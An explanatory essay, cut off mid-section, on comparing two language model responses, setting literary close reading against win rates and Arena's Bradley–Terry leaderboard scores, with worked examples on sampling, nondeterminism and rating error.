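# Comparing two language model responses side by side: close reading and leaderboard-style evaluation

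## Two ways of comparing two model responses

A large language model is a program that takes in a piece of text, called the prompt, and produces more text to follow it, called the response. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. There are now many competing models, and new versions keep coming out, so people often need to compare two of them. A common way is to give both the same prompt and put their responses side by side. How people then compare the responses depends a good deal on their training. Engineers who build and test models mostly ask which response is better and add up the answers over many pairs. Literary scholars ask how the two texts differ, using close reading, a slower method their field has practiced for a century.

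An invented example shows how these questions differ. Someone writes the prompt "My sister wants to borrow money again. Should I tell her I can't?" and gets two responses.

> Response A (invented): Yes. Tell her soon and keep it short: "I can't lend you money this time." You don't owe her a list of reasons.

> Response B (invented): That sounds like a hard position. Before you talk to her, it might help to think about what you could offer instead, perhaps some time or help with a budget. Many people find that gentle honesty protects a relationship.

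When asked which response is better, a person who wanted a straight answer will probably pick A, and a person who is upset about the situation may well pick B. Either way, they give only a single letter and don't have to explain their choice.

A and B are more alike than their tones, blunt in A and kind in B, first suggest. Only A answers the prompt's yes-or-no question with a yes, but B's phrase "before you talk to her" assumes the conversation will happen, so B also implies that the person should tell the sister. A is also softer than it first seems. The sentence it suggests saying to the sister ends with "this time", although the person had written "again". Refusing only this time leaves the next time open, which may be exactly what the person was hoping to avoid. These details don't settle which response is better, since a reader could prefer A because "this time" lets the sister save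 face.

### Why one prompt has many responses

A language model produces a response one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, software called the sampler selects one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. *LLMbench* (David M. Berry, 2026), a paper on a tool for reading two responses together, describes a finished sentence as the trace of a sequence of such selections.

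Suppose that a model's response to the prompt about the sister has a 40% chance of starting with the token "Yes" and a 35% chance of starting with "That". The first token affects what follows, since few texts that open with a flat "Yes" go on to remark on how hard the position is. So the same model could have produced both A and B.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so a little uncertainty at each step quickly makes any exact response unlikely. If a response has 50 tokens and the model gave each a probability of 70%, the probability of getting exactly that text is 0.7^50, or about 2 in 100 million.

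The temperature setting controls how much chance affects a response. At zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token. Above zero, it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, and higher settings give unlikely tokens a better chance. Berry sent one question, about an essay by the novelist Italo Calvino, five times to Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model. The first three responses were 442, 409 and 368 words long, and the average overlap in wording between any two of the five was 42.4%. A draw is a response regarded as one sample from the many that the model could have produced for the prompt.

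### Counting verdicts

A preference vote is a judgment of whether response A is better, response B is better, or the two tie. The voter is often a person but can also be a model judge, which is a language model instructed to say which of two responses is better, often with a reason.

A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against another model, under a stated rule for ties. For example, a model with 48 wins, 32 losses and 20 ties has a win rate of 58% if each tie counts as half a win, and 60% if ties are excluded.

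A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by a score built from many comparisons or tests. Arena, the best-known vote-based leaderboard, collects votes from the public and converts them into ratings. Others, such as HELM and BIG-bench, instead report how models perform across large sets of tasks.

### Close reading

Close reading is the slow interpretation of a text's wording, tone and structure, argued from quoted passages. The modern practice goes back to a classroom experiment at Cambridge in the 1920s, though commentators on scripture had read carefully long before that. *Practical Criticism* (Richards, 1929) describes the experiment. I. A. Richards handed out printed sheets of four poems without the authors' names. The poets ranged from Shakespeare to Ella Wheeler Wilcox, a writer of popular verse. His audience, mostly undergraduates studying English, had a week to write anonymous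 comments. About 60% did so, and few of them had read any poem fewer than four times.

Richards was astonished to find that a large proportion of these willing and fairly well-trained readers could not make out the plain sense of the poems, quite apart from any finer meaning. He concluded that readers have to understand a poem before they judge it. He wrote that critics do have to decide what a poem is worth, but that this question nearly always settles itself once a reader has fully grasped the poem.

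He still counted votes, and an appendix to the book gives the rough percentage of favourable and unfavourable comments on each poem. A sonnet by John Donne got 30% in favour. A poem by the clergyman G. A. Studdert Kennedy got 53%, although Studdert Kennedy had told Richards that no critic could be harsher on his verses than he would be himself. Richards warned readers not to rely on the table, because he thought people liked and disliked the poems for such different reasons that "no numerical estimate could have much significance". The comments do at least show that the reasons varied. One admirer of the first poem praised verse that "moves forward with a gentle motion", and another praised the same lines because the words seemed to be "almost tumbling over each other", but a table of votes counts both comments the same way.

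According to the University of Cambridge's *Introduction to Practical Criticism*, the exercise was meant to make students concentrate on "the words on the page" and set aside received opinion. Richards's student William Empson turned it into a method in *Seven Types of Ambiguity* (1930), which works out the multiple meanings of poems. In the United States, the New Critics, including Cleanth Brooks and John Crowe Ransom, adopted it. They used short passages to show how ambiguity, irony and paradox held a work together, and usually paid little attention to when or why it was written. In *The Invention of Close Reading*, Dan Sinykin (2025) dates their dominance in American universities to between the 1940s and the 1960s.

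*A Century of "Close Reading"* (Newstok, 2025), which draws on an archive of more than 2,500 statements about the practice, reports that the New Critics seldom used the phrase "close reading", though they are now the critics most associated with it. The phrase caught on only in the late 1960s, as a name that opponents of the New Criticism used for its method. Today almost all literature scholars do close reading, whatever their politics or interest in history.

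Literary critics still disagree about what close reading is. John Guillory defines it as showing the work of reading, and nothing more. Sinykin objects that the writer of a good close reading selects and arranges material to persuade, rather than recording what went through the reader's head, and quotes the text as evidence for an argument. Sinykin's definition is more useful for comparing responses because it gives other people something to check. Leonardo's *Close Reading for the Twenty-First Century* (2026), a review of a book that Sinykin edited with Johanna Winant, lists the steps of such an argument. The reader sets the scene, notices a surprising detail, explains what it does in its immediate context, argues from there to the whole text, and ends with a more general question. Sinykin and Winant insist that nobody follows these steps in order.

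The evidence in a close reading is the wording, which can count against a claim as well as for it. Sui, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *KRISTEVA*, a test of how well language models interpret literature, describe close reading as a field where there may be no single right answer but some answers are clearly wrong. In the invented pair, anyone who maintains that B contains no advice to talk to the sister has to explain away "before you talk to her". Whether A is cold or merely brisk is much more open, but a reader who calls it cold has to point to the words that make it so. The reader's own history doesn't count as evidence. Someone who once lost money to a sister may bristle at B for reasons that have nothing to do with B. Richards called such personal associations "mnemonic irrelevances" and listed them among the ten main difficulties that readers run into.

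### Distant reading

Close reading is slow, so it covers very little. Franco Moretti made this complaint in *Conjectures on World Literature* (2000) and proposed "distant reading" instead. There are perhaps thirty to sixty thousand nineteenth-century British novels, and no one will ever read them all. He argued that scholars who put so much effort into single texts must be assuming that only a few texts matter. He said anyone who wants to understand a whole literature should study units much smaller than a text, such as devices or themes, or much larger, such as genres, even if that means losing sight of the text itself.

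For his own example, Moretti went through more than twenty studies by other historians, covering four continents and two hundred years, to test the idea that the modern novel usually begins as a compromise between a foreign form and local material. This involved no computing. *A Genealogy of Distant Reading* (Underwood, 2017) traces the practice further back, to scholars who borrowed from social science decades before the internet. Today, though, "distant reading" mostly means statistics computed over large collections of text.

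Leaderboards differ from distant reading in what they count, although both reduce many texts to a few numbers. A researcher who collects a thousand responses and counts how often "perhaps" occurs in them is doing distant reading, and the result describes the texts. A leaderboard built on votes counts people's verdicts, so its totals contain no information about the words in the responses.

### The model or the text

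Berry contrasted evaluation tools with close reading in April 2026. He wrote that the tools use the text as evidence for claims about the model: "Their analytical object is the model, not the text the model produces." Close reading aims to understand the text itself.

In a leaderboard-style evaluation, voters might prefer model X to model Y 58% of the time over 500 prompts. This result is a claim about those voters and prompts as well as the two models. Removing one pair of responses would shift the figure by only a fraction of a percentage point, but the claim would be in doubt if new samples or different voters gave a different figure. The result doesn't show what voters liked about X's responses.

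"Response A supplies a refusal that expires" describes 23 words in one response. The claim would hold even if no model ever wrote "this time" again, and it fails if someone offers a reading that makes better sense of those words in context. It cannot support the sentence "this model gives weak refusals", which is a claim about the model, because one sampled response is very weak evidence for how a model behaves.

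Berry adds a complication that Richards never faced. The tools literary scholars have built for studying texts on a computer assume that the text is fixed. A reader can take every word of a poem as the poet's choice and ask what that choice means, but in a model's response "this time" may have been only slightly more likely than "right now", and another run might have ended the sentence differently. Berry therefore wants readers to consider both the text as it stands and the fact that it is one draw among many. Intention, which Richards counted as one of four kinds of meaning alongside sense, feeling and tone, also becomes harder to interpret. A reader can describe the tone of response B easily enough, but it is far from clear whose intention its "perhaps" would express.

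The choice of approach tends to depend on the decision to be made. A developer with two versions of a model must release one, and wants to know which does better over a wide range of prompts. Google's LLM Comparator, which displays win rates for a pair of models, serves such developers. A company deciding which model to pay for can look at a public leaderboard, or run a few hundred of its own prompts through two candidates and have its staff vote. Scholars of generated text usually have nothing to release or buy. Berry put the Calvino question to Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o and looked at how each response began. GPT-4o started with the essay's history, a lecture in Turin in 1967, while Gemini went almost at once to what the essay is about.

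## Setting up the pair: question, prompts, repeated samples and layout

Which two responses to compare depends on what someone wants to know. A person choosing a model needs each candidate's responses to the prompts they expect to send. Someone who wants to know what an update changed needs responses from the old and new versions, with everything else the same. A scholar studying how generated text works may need only one model, which can be an old one, sampled many times.

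### The question

Updates are hard to study because the old version may disappear. Berry points out that companies often change a model's weights, safety filters or routing without publishing full details, sometimes under the same version name. People can reread a response they saved with its prompt, model name, temperature and date, but they may not be able to generate another like it. Anyone who wants to study an update therefore needs to collect responses before it arrives.

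The question also affects how long the answer stays useful. Ehud Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, objects to tables in research papers that show which model scored higher on a task. By the time anyone reads the paper, newer models have usually replaced the ones in the table. Reiter wrote in March 2026, when GPT 5.4 was OpenAI's latest model. By May or June, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, were trying out their test questions on GPT-5.5.

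Reiter's example is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study in which people acted out medical scenarios and asked a model for help. They identified a relevant condition 42% to 54% of the time with GPT-4o and 34% to 40% with Command R+. Reiter doesn't find this gap interesting, because it gives no reason to expect GPT 5.4 to beat Command A, the newer model from Command R+'s maker. He finds it more interesting that people without a model, who could use a search engine, did better than either group, at 55% to 67%. He finds it most interesting that all three models in the study did much better when the researchers gave them the scenario directly. The models had the medical knowledge, but it often got lost in conversation with an ordinary person. A weakness that several models share may come from the technology in general.

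This is a good argument about research papers, which people read for years. It applies less to a company that has to pick a model this month, because the company will use the result immediately and can repeat the test later. Weaknesses that models share can also disappear. Reiter accepts that a newer model might do better on the medical task, but asks for solid experimental evidence before anyone claims it does.

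### The prompts

The most useful prompts for choosing a model are the ones people will actually send. In *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) interviewed eight people who built or studied systems based on language models, including two doctors and three start-up founders or technology chiefs. All eight said that automatic evaluations had not helped them develop their applications. Several had compared benchmark scores with how well models worked for their own purpose and found no correlation. All of them read outputs by hand instead, and one founder had printed and read a thousand. The sample was small and came from the researchers' own networks, so these experiences may not be typical, but trying a few dozen of one's own prompts takes little effort.

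A comparison should change one thing at a time. If the new model gets a politer prompt or a higher temperature than the old one, nobody can tell which change caused a difference in the responses. Berry ran the Calvino prompt once at each of six temperatures. Gemini's response at temperature zero had 48 distinct words for every 100 words of text, and its response at 2.0 had 61. A reader who didn't know the settings might well have thought the one with the richer vocabulary came from a different model.

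Reiter makes the same complaint about studies of prompts. If GPT-4o does slightly better with one wording than another, a later model may not. People who write prompts for a product therefore have to repeat the comparison when the model changes.

### Repeated samples

Berry's figures show how easily a reader can mistake chance for a difference between models. As a baseline, his five Gemini responses to the Calvino prompt overlapped by 42.4% on average. In a separate test, he made small changes to the prompt and measured each new response's overlap with the response to the original prompt. The overlap was 33% after adding a period, 35% after adding "please", 38% after rephrasing the prompt as a question, and 41% after adding "step by step". In a third test, one Gemini response and one GPT-4o response overlapped by 37.1%.

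Each altered prompt had only one response, so most of the variation in overlap between 33% and 41% could easily be chance. The response to the original prompt may also have been unusual. Compared with running Gemini again, the overlap was only about 5 percentage points lower with another company's model but 9 points lower with an added period, and a period is unlikely to matter more than the choice of model.

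These figures come from one prompt, and Berry collected them in separate runs. They may not even use the same measure. The Gemini and GPT-4o responses had 65 distinct words in common. Gemini's had another 121 that GPT-4o's lacked, and GPT-4o's had 99 that Gemini's lacked. One way to measure overlap is to double the shared words and divide by the sizes of the two vocabularies added together:

2 × 65 / (186 + 164) = 130 / 350 = 37.1%

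Another is Jaccard similarity, which divides the shared words by all the distinct words found in either response:

65 / (65 + 121 + 99) = 65 / 285 = 22.8%

Berry reports both results for the two models but doesn't give a formula for the 42.4%. If he used the first method, changing the model altered the wording only slightly more than running Gemini again did. If the 42.4% is a Jaccard figure, it should be compared with 22.8%, and changing the model made a big difference.

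Collecting five responses from each model and using one measure throughout avoids this doubt. That gives 10 pairs within each model and 25 pairs across the two. If the pairs across models are about as alike as the pairs within them, the models' wording hardly differs on that measure. The models could still differ in other ways, such as meaning, which word overlap doesn't measure. For example, "Lend her the money" and "Don't lend her the money" give opposite advice but share nearly all their words.

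Repeated samples matter for correctness too. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated try and every variant. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points.

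Part of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent tries in a row right about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures probably overstate how often models get easy questions wrong in general. Still, one correct response from each of two models is weak evidence that they are equally reliable.

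### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, a setting Berry calls deterministic, the sampler no longer picks at random, but in practice the same prompt can still produce different responses. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different responses, and the most common came up 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

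The variation comes from rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

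A server that runs a language model processes many people's prompts together in batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and the software may add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which very slightly changes the score for each token. This usually has no effect, but *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost tied for first place, such a small change can be enough to swap them. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the response can differ too.

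Such swaps don't follow a simple pattern. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt through a small Qwen model alone and then in batches of 8, 32 and 128. Only the batch of 8 changed the response, starting at token 58. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the type and number of graphics chips can also change a response at temperature zero, and that storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removes nearly all the variation.

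Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, and then all 1,000 responses were identical. The new calculations were slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a speed test on a smaller model. Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so people who use a company's model over the internet can expect some variation even at temperature zero. A response at temperature zero also may not be typical of what a product's users see if the product runs at a higher temperature.

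### Names and order

Voters and readers shouldn't know which model produced which response until they have voted or finished their notes. A voter who pays for one of the models, or dislikes the company behind it, may favor a side without meaning to. Knowing the model can bias readers in more ways, because they interpret the responses as well as choose between them. A reader who knows which model is newer may describe its "perhaps" as careful and the older model's "perhaps" as evasive.

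Richards removed the poets' names for this sort of reason. Gero and colleagues took a similar precaution in an experiment where people listed differences between two models. Some participants wrote whole paragraphs or put two differences in one bullet point, so a researcher had to decide what counted as a single difference. The researcher did this without knowing who had written each list or which of two interfaces the writer had used.

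Hiding names doesn't always conceal which model wrote a response, since the response may mention the model's name and regular users may recognize its style. Readers studying an update eventually need to know which version is which. They can write down their observations before looking at the names.

Order matters because people may favor a response for its position. Suppose two models are equally good, but voters pick the response on the left 55% of the time. Model X would then have an expected win rate of 55% if it were always on the left, but 50% if a coin toss decided its side each time. Model judges can also favor a position, so the order should be randomized for them too.

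A coin toss helps less with a single pair, because no other pairs balance it out. Whichever response comes first can set the standard for the other. In the invented pair about the sister, B may seem evasive after A's flat "Yes", and A may seem curt after B's sympathy. Reading the pair again in the opposite order helps, as does having two people start with different responses and compare notes.

### One at a time or two together

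People can also compare two responses by scoring each one alone and then comparing the scores. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a difference. They used news translations, with 377 segments from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German, each one or more sentences long. For each language pair, they chose five pairs of translation systems that an automatic measure rated as close in quality, because similar systems are harder to compare.

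Professional translators judged the segments in three settings. In the first, they saw one translation at a time and marked its errors, giving each a category (such as accuracy or fluency) and a severity. A major error usually lost the translation 5 points and a minor one 1 point. In the second, they did the same with two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and said only that one was better, that one was much better, or that the two were about the same. The same three translators judged each translation in all three settings.

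The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the translators agreed on which translation was better. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When translators marked errors, the translation with fewer penalty points counted as better. The researchers also checked how often a translator who marked an error in one translation marked it in the other when both shared the same wording.

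| Song and colleagues' results | One at a time, marking errors | Two together, marking errors | Two together, choosing the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement (alpha), English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in both, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | no errors marked |
| Shared errors marked in both, English to German | 45% | 79% | no errors marked |
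| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

The Chinese-to-English figures leave out segments judged by one translator who marked far more errors than the others, so they cover 220 of the 377 segments.

The biggest change is in how consistently people marked errors. A translator working on one text at a time often marked a mistake in one translation and missed the identical mistake in the other. Identical mistakes therefore led to different scores, which helps explain why ties were so rare in this setting. Agreement improved much less, and even the highest alpha, 0.36, is low for professionals doing their usual work.

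The side-by-side layout may not be the only reason consistency improved. About half of the improvement also appeared between translations that nobody had seen together, where consistency rose from 27% to 47% for Chinese to English and from 46% to 64% for English to German. Song and colleagues suggest that judging translations side by side sharpened the translators' standards in general. But the researchers had collected the one-at-a-time judgments in 2023, for another purpose, and the rest in 2024, so another year of practice could have had the same effect.

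Choosing the better translation without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors one text at a time, and it mostly gave the same result. For Chinese to English, all three settings favored the same system in every pair. For English to German, choosing without marking reversed the order of one pair, but the difference it found there was not statistically significant. The cheaper method is therefore enough for someone who only needs a ranking, but not for someone who wants to know what is wrong with a translation.

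These segments were much shorter than most language model responses. The Chinese-to-English ones averaged about 32 words, whereas Gemini's responses about Calvino averaged 386. Longer texts seem harder to choose between. When English-to-German translators only had to pick the better text, their agreement was 0.31 for the shortest third of segments (about 11 words each) and 0.16 for the longest third (about 129 words each). In Chinese-to-English, agreement was also highest on the shortest segments, though it wasn't lowest on the longest. People who vote on two long responses may agree even less.

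### Why seeing both changes the judgment

Psychologists have studied the same choice outside language. In the 1990s, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, and another had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more if it was the new-looking one. People who saw both offered more for the larger one. Hsee called these separate and joint evaluation. He argued that some qualities are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad.

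The number of suggestions in a response may work like the number of entries. A person who gets four suggestions about the sister probably won't wonder whether there should have been seven. When both responses are on the screen, seven looks more thorough than four, and this could decide a vote. But users normally see only one response, so a side-by-side vote can reward a quality they would hardly notice.

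Song and colleagues found little sign of such reversals, since the same systems mostly came out ahead whether translators saw one text or two. One system also appeared in two English-to-German pairs, and its error score was nearly the same in both. However, the translators had a detailed list of errors to look for, which people usually don't have when asked which response they prefer.

According to Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, people compare two things by matching their parts and the relations between those parts. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (2025) gives the example of comparing an atom to a planetary system, and explains that each part of one thing can match at most one part of the other. In that comparison, the nucleus matches the sun and the electrons match the planets.

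Matching produces what Gentner and Arthur Markman called alignable differences, which are differences between corresponding parts. A car and a motorcycle both have wheels, so four wheels against two is an alignable difference. A car's seat belts have no counterpart on most motorcycles, so they are a nonalignable difference. Gentner and Markman found that people could list more differences between similar things, such as a hotel and a motel, than between unrelated ones, such as a magazine and a kitten. Similar things have more corresponding parts, so they can have more alignable differences.

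In the invented pair, A's "Tell her soon" and B's "Before you talk to her" both concern the timing of the conversation, so the difference is alignable. B's remark about what "many people find" has no counterpart in A, so a reader going back and forth between the two is more likely to miss it. Comparison is even less help in noticing what both responses leave out, such as the question of whether the sister paid back the last loan, which could matter more than anything in their wording. Readers can guard against this by checking each response against the prompt before comparing the two.

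A developer who wants to know whether users will be satisfied should have at least some people rate single responses, since that is closer to how people use a model. Side-by-side reading is better for finding what changed between two versions, because small differences are hard to remember from one text to the next.

### Many responses at once

Two columns are not enough when each model has 25 responses. Gero and colleagues built an interface for this situation that shows every response in full. It can arrange the responses in a grid, for example with a column for each model and a row for each sample, and highlight phrases that recur across responses or words that set one response apart from the rest.

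Its most elaborate feature finds sentences that serve the same purpose in different responses. The program starts with each sentence in its own group, then goes through all pairs, beginning with those that share the most words. It merges the groups of two sentences if the sentences are similar enough and appear at about the same point in their responses, as long as the merged group's sentences come mostly from different responses. The grid can then show each group in its own color. Another view separates the sentences from their responses and lists matching ones under one another, with repeated words in gray.

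The researchers tested the interface on 24 graduate students and compared it with a plain list of responses. Each student used both, and the researchers varied which came first. In one task, students chose and edited one of nine versions of an email. The new interface made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. In the other task, they had ten minutes to list differences between 25 responses from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They listed significantly more differences with the new interface. They also worked longer with it, for 9.7 minutes on average instead of 8.8, and students who worked longer tended to list more, so some of the benefit may have come from working longer. The count also doesn't distinguish real differences from mistaken ones.

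Gero and colleagues then watched people use the interface for their own work. A journalist who looked at 50 responses noticed that her prompt had failed once. She wanted to build the prompt into a web application, where a single bad output would break later steps. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, someone who looks at five responses has only about a 10% chance of seeing a failure. Highlighting matching sentences worked less well for a writer generating poems and stories, because the responses varied so much that there was nothing to highlight. A user comparing trademarks found it hard to understand sentences without the text around them.

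*AbstractExplorer* (Gu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a later tool from an overlapping team, matches sentences by purpose, even if they share no words. It was designed around Gentner's theory to help researchers read more than 1,000 abstracts from one conference. Readers choose an aspect, such as a paper's method, and see the sentences about it from all the abstracts. A language model divides each sentence into phrases and labels each phrase's role. The tool gives each role a color, groups sentences with the same structure, and lines up their matching phrases. In a test with 24 people that included eye tracking, the ordering, coloring and alignment worked best in combination.

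Readers have to trust the labels, though, and in early interviews one researcher doubted they would agree with someone else's idea of which parts of a text were important. Legal experts in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* (2025) thought AbstractExplorer would be useful for contracts, which tend to follow a pattern, but some doubted it would work for memos and other texts that vary more in style.

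Matching by purpose would suit Berry's pair well, because GPT-4o and Gemini opened so differently that sentences at the same point in the two responses often serve different purposes. Another solution is to ask for a fixed structure. *OPEN RESPONSE EXPLORER* (Gu, Chen and Glassman, 2026) describes a system in which students write their answers in separate boxes, each labeled with a purpose, so that classmates can easily compare them. A prompt could ask two models to do the same. This would make their responses much easier to line up, but it would remove the difference in their openings, which was one of the first things Berry noticed.

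## Counting preferences: win rates, ratings and their error

Arena, the vote-based leaderboard, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. In 2026, it reported more than 10 million monthly users and more than 82 million total votes.

### From a prompt to a vote

In Battle Mode, a person types a prompt and gets responses from two models whose names are hidden. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the person can keep chatting with the same two models, and that the site picks new ones after each vote. The person can vote that A is better, B is better, the two tie, or both are bad. In a welcome message, LMArena told voters that they would not be paid and were under no pressure to vote when unsure.

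According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear right after the vote, and only votes cast before then count toward the rankings. Some of the models are unreleased and appear under codenames. Arena earns its money by selling evaluations to companies, including those whose models it ranks.

Arena then discards some votes, using filters described in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One filter limits how often the same popular prompt can count, which removes about 10% of votes. Another discards conversations in which someone tries to find out which model is answering, which removes less than 4% of votes. Since September 2025, a third has removed votes from people whose voting looks arbitrary.

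In May 2026, Arena also began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles partway through. In these votes, people favored the response on the left, as well as models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them when it calculates scores.

### From votes to a score

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a single number. The gap between two models' numbers predicts how often one beats the other:

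P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B) / 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the time. A gap of 100 points predicts that the higher model wins 64% of the time, and a gap of 200 points predicts 76%. At 400 points the prediction is 91%, which is the same as odds of 10 to 1. (Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing.)

Chess ratings use the same formula, but a chess player's rating changes after each game. Arena's software uses all the votes together to find the scores that make those votes most probable. If there were only two models, the gap between their scores would reproduce the win rate between them. With many models, no set of scores will match every pair's win rate exactly, so the scores are the best overall fit.

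The basic formula does not allow for ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) explains that Arena therefore counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. In the Hugging Face discussion thread *Human level representation?*, a user quoted older scoring code that treated "both bad" votes the same way. Under that rule, a tie between two excellent responses has the same effect as a "both bad" vote on two useless ones.

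Counting ties as half wins also brings scores closer together. In the earlier example of a model with 20 ties in 100 comparisons, it lowered the win rate from 60% to 58%, which shrinks the model's lead on Arena's scale from 70 points to 56.

Statisticians have long had versions of the model that give ties their own probability. Ameli and colleagues tried two of them on Arena's votes and found errors of more than 10% in the predicted ties. Both versions used one setting for how readily any two language models tie, and the fit improved greatly when the researchers let that setting vary by language model.

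### A worked example

The Chinese technology news site IT之家 republishes Arena's tables every week. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives the text table for November 16 to 22. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points (±10), based on 4,262 votes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503 (±9), based on 5,216 votes. The gap is 24 points:

10^(−24/400) = 0.871

1 / (1 + 0.871) = 53.4%

So if people compared the two directly and nobody called a tie, first-place Carbon should beat the seventh-place model about 53 times out of 100, which is a smaller difference than you might expect from their ranks.

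The ± figures are 95% intervals. If the two errors are independent, the error in the gap is √(10² + 9²), or about 13.5 points. The gap is then between 10.5 and 37.5 points, and the predicted win rate between about 51.5% and 55.4%. Carbon is probably ahead, but perhaps only slightly.

This calculation depends on the rating scale, and published descriptions of that scale differ. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of Arena's formula in which a 400-point gap means odds of only 2.7 to 1. On that scale, a 24-point gap would predict a win rate of 51.5% instead of 53.4%.

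The error margin IT之家 lists for Carbon, ±10 points, shows that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, not 2.7 to 1. If its opponents are of similar strength, Carbon's 4,262 votes give a win rate accurate to about 1.5 percentage points. Near 50%, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points on the 10-to-1 scale and 16 on the 2.7-to-1 scale, so the margin should be about ±10 on the first and ±24 on the second.

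The 53.4% also depends on style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates scores as if the two responses had the same length and formatting. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started Arena, described how it adjusts for length and the number of headers, bold phrases and list items. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores, takes Carbon's score from the style-controlled text table and labels that table the default view. An Arena employee replying to andreferretti in *Text style control is out of sync* also treated the site's table as style-controlled. The 53.4% is therefore a prediction for responses with similar length and formatting. Carbon would win more than 53.4% of real votes if voters prefer its style, and less if they prefer Fable's.

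Someone who doesn't trust the scores could collect votes between the two models directly. With a result of 53.4%, the 95% interval excludes 50% only after about 800 decisive votes (votes that aren't ties). But if Carbon's true win rate is 53.4%, about half of all samples of that size will show a lower rate, and their intervals will include 50%. Raising the chance of a clear answer to 80% takes about 1,650 decisive votes. Few people testing models on their own prompts will collect that many, so they usually can't tell which of two models this close is better.

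Ranks exaggerate small gaps. In the same table, the models from seventh to tenth place are within 2 points of each other. Huang and colleagues describe another way Arena has ranked models, which takes the error into account. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Fable 5.2's interval ends at 1512. Only the intervals of Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, which start at 1517 and 1515 respectively, lie entirely above it, so Fable 5.2 would share third place under this rule.

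Some models also have far more votes than others. Claude Opus 4.6, in eighth place, had 84,188 votes, about 20 times as many as Carbon. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a study that fitted several rating systems to part of a dataset and checked them against win rates in the rest. Bradley–Terry could be accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, it could make a new model look stronger than it was. Glicko, a system from competitive video games, gave the most consistent results.

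In July 2025, Arena began giving more weight to votes on models that appear less often. This keeps the models with the most votes from dominating the fit, but it doesn't add votes for the others. Arena noted that the change widened its intervals and would produce more ties between models.

### One score per model

When each model has a single score, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. Suppose model A beats model B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats model C at 3 to 1. The scores then imply that A beats C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time, even if nobody has ever compared them. In rating points, the gaps of 120 and 191 add up to 311. Arena can therefore rank hundreds of models in one table without collecting many votes on every pair.

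People don't always choose this way. The economist Gérard Debreu pointed out in 1960 that the rule fails when two options are nearly identical. Suppose someone can choose between a jazz album and two recordings of the same symphony, one played slightly better than the other. Whether people prefer the symphony or the jazz is a matter of taste, so each recording might win about half the time against the album. The two recordings would then have almost equal scores, which predicts a near-even split between them. But when people hear the two recordings one after the other, most will pick the better one.

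Language models come in families of near-copies. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested whether the same thing happens with them. They used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, they sorted the pairs of models by how closely they were related. Then they estimated a multiplier for each kind of pair:

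log-odds of A beating B = multiplier × (score of A − score of B)

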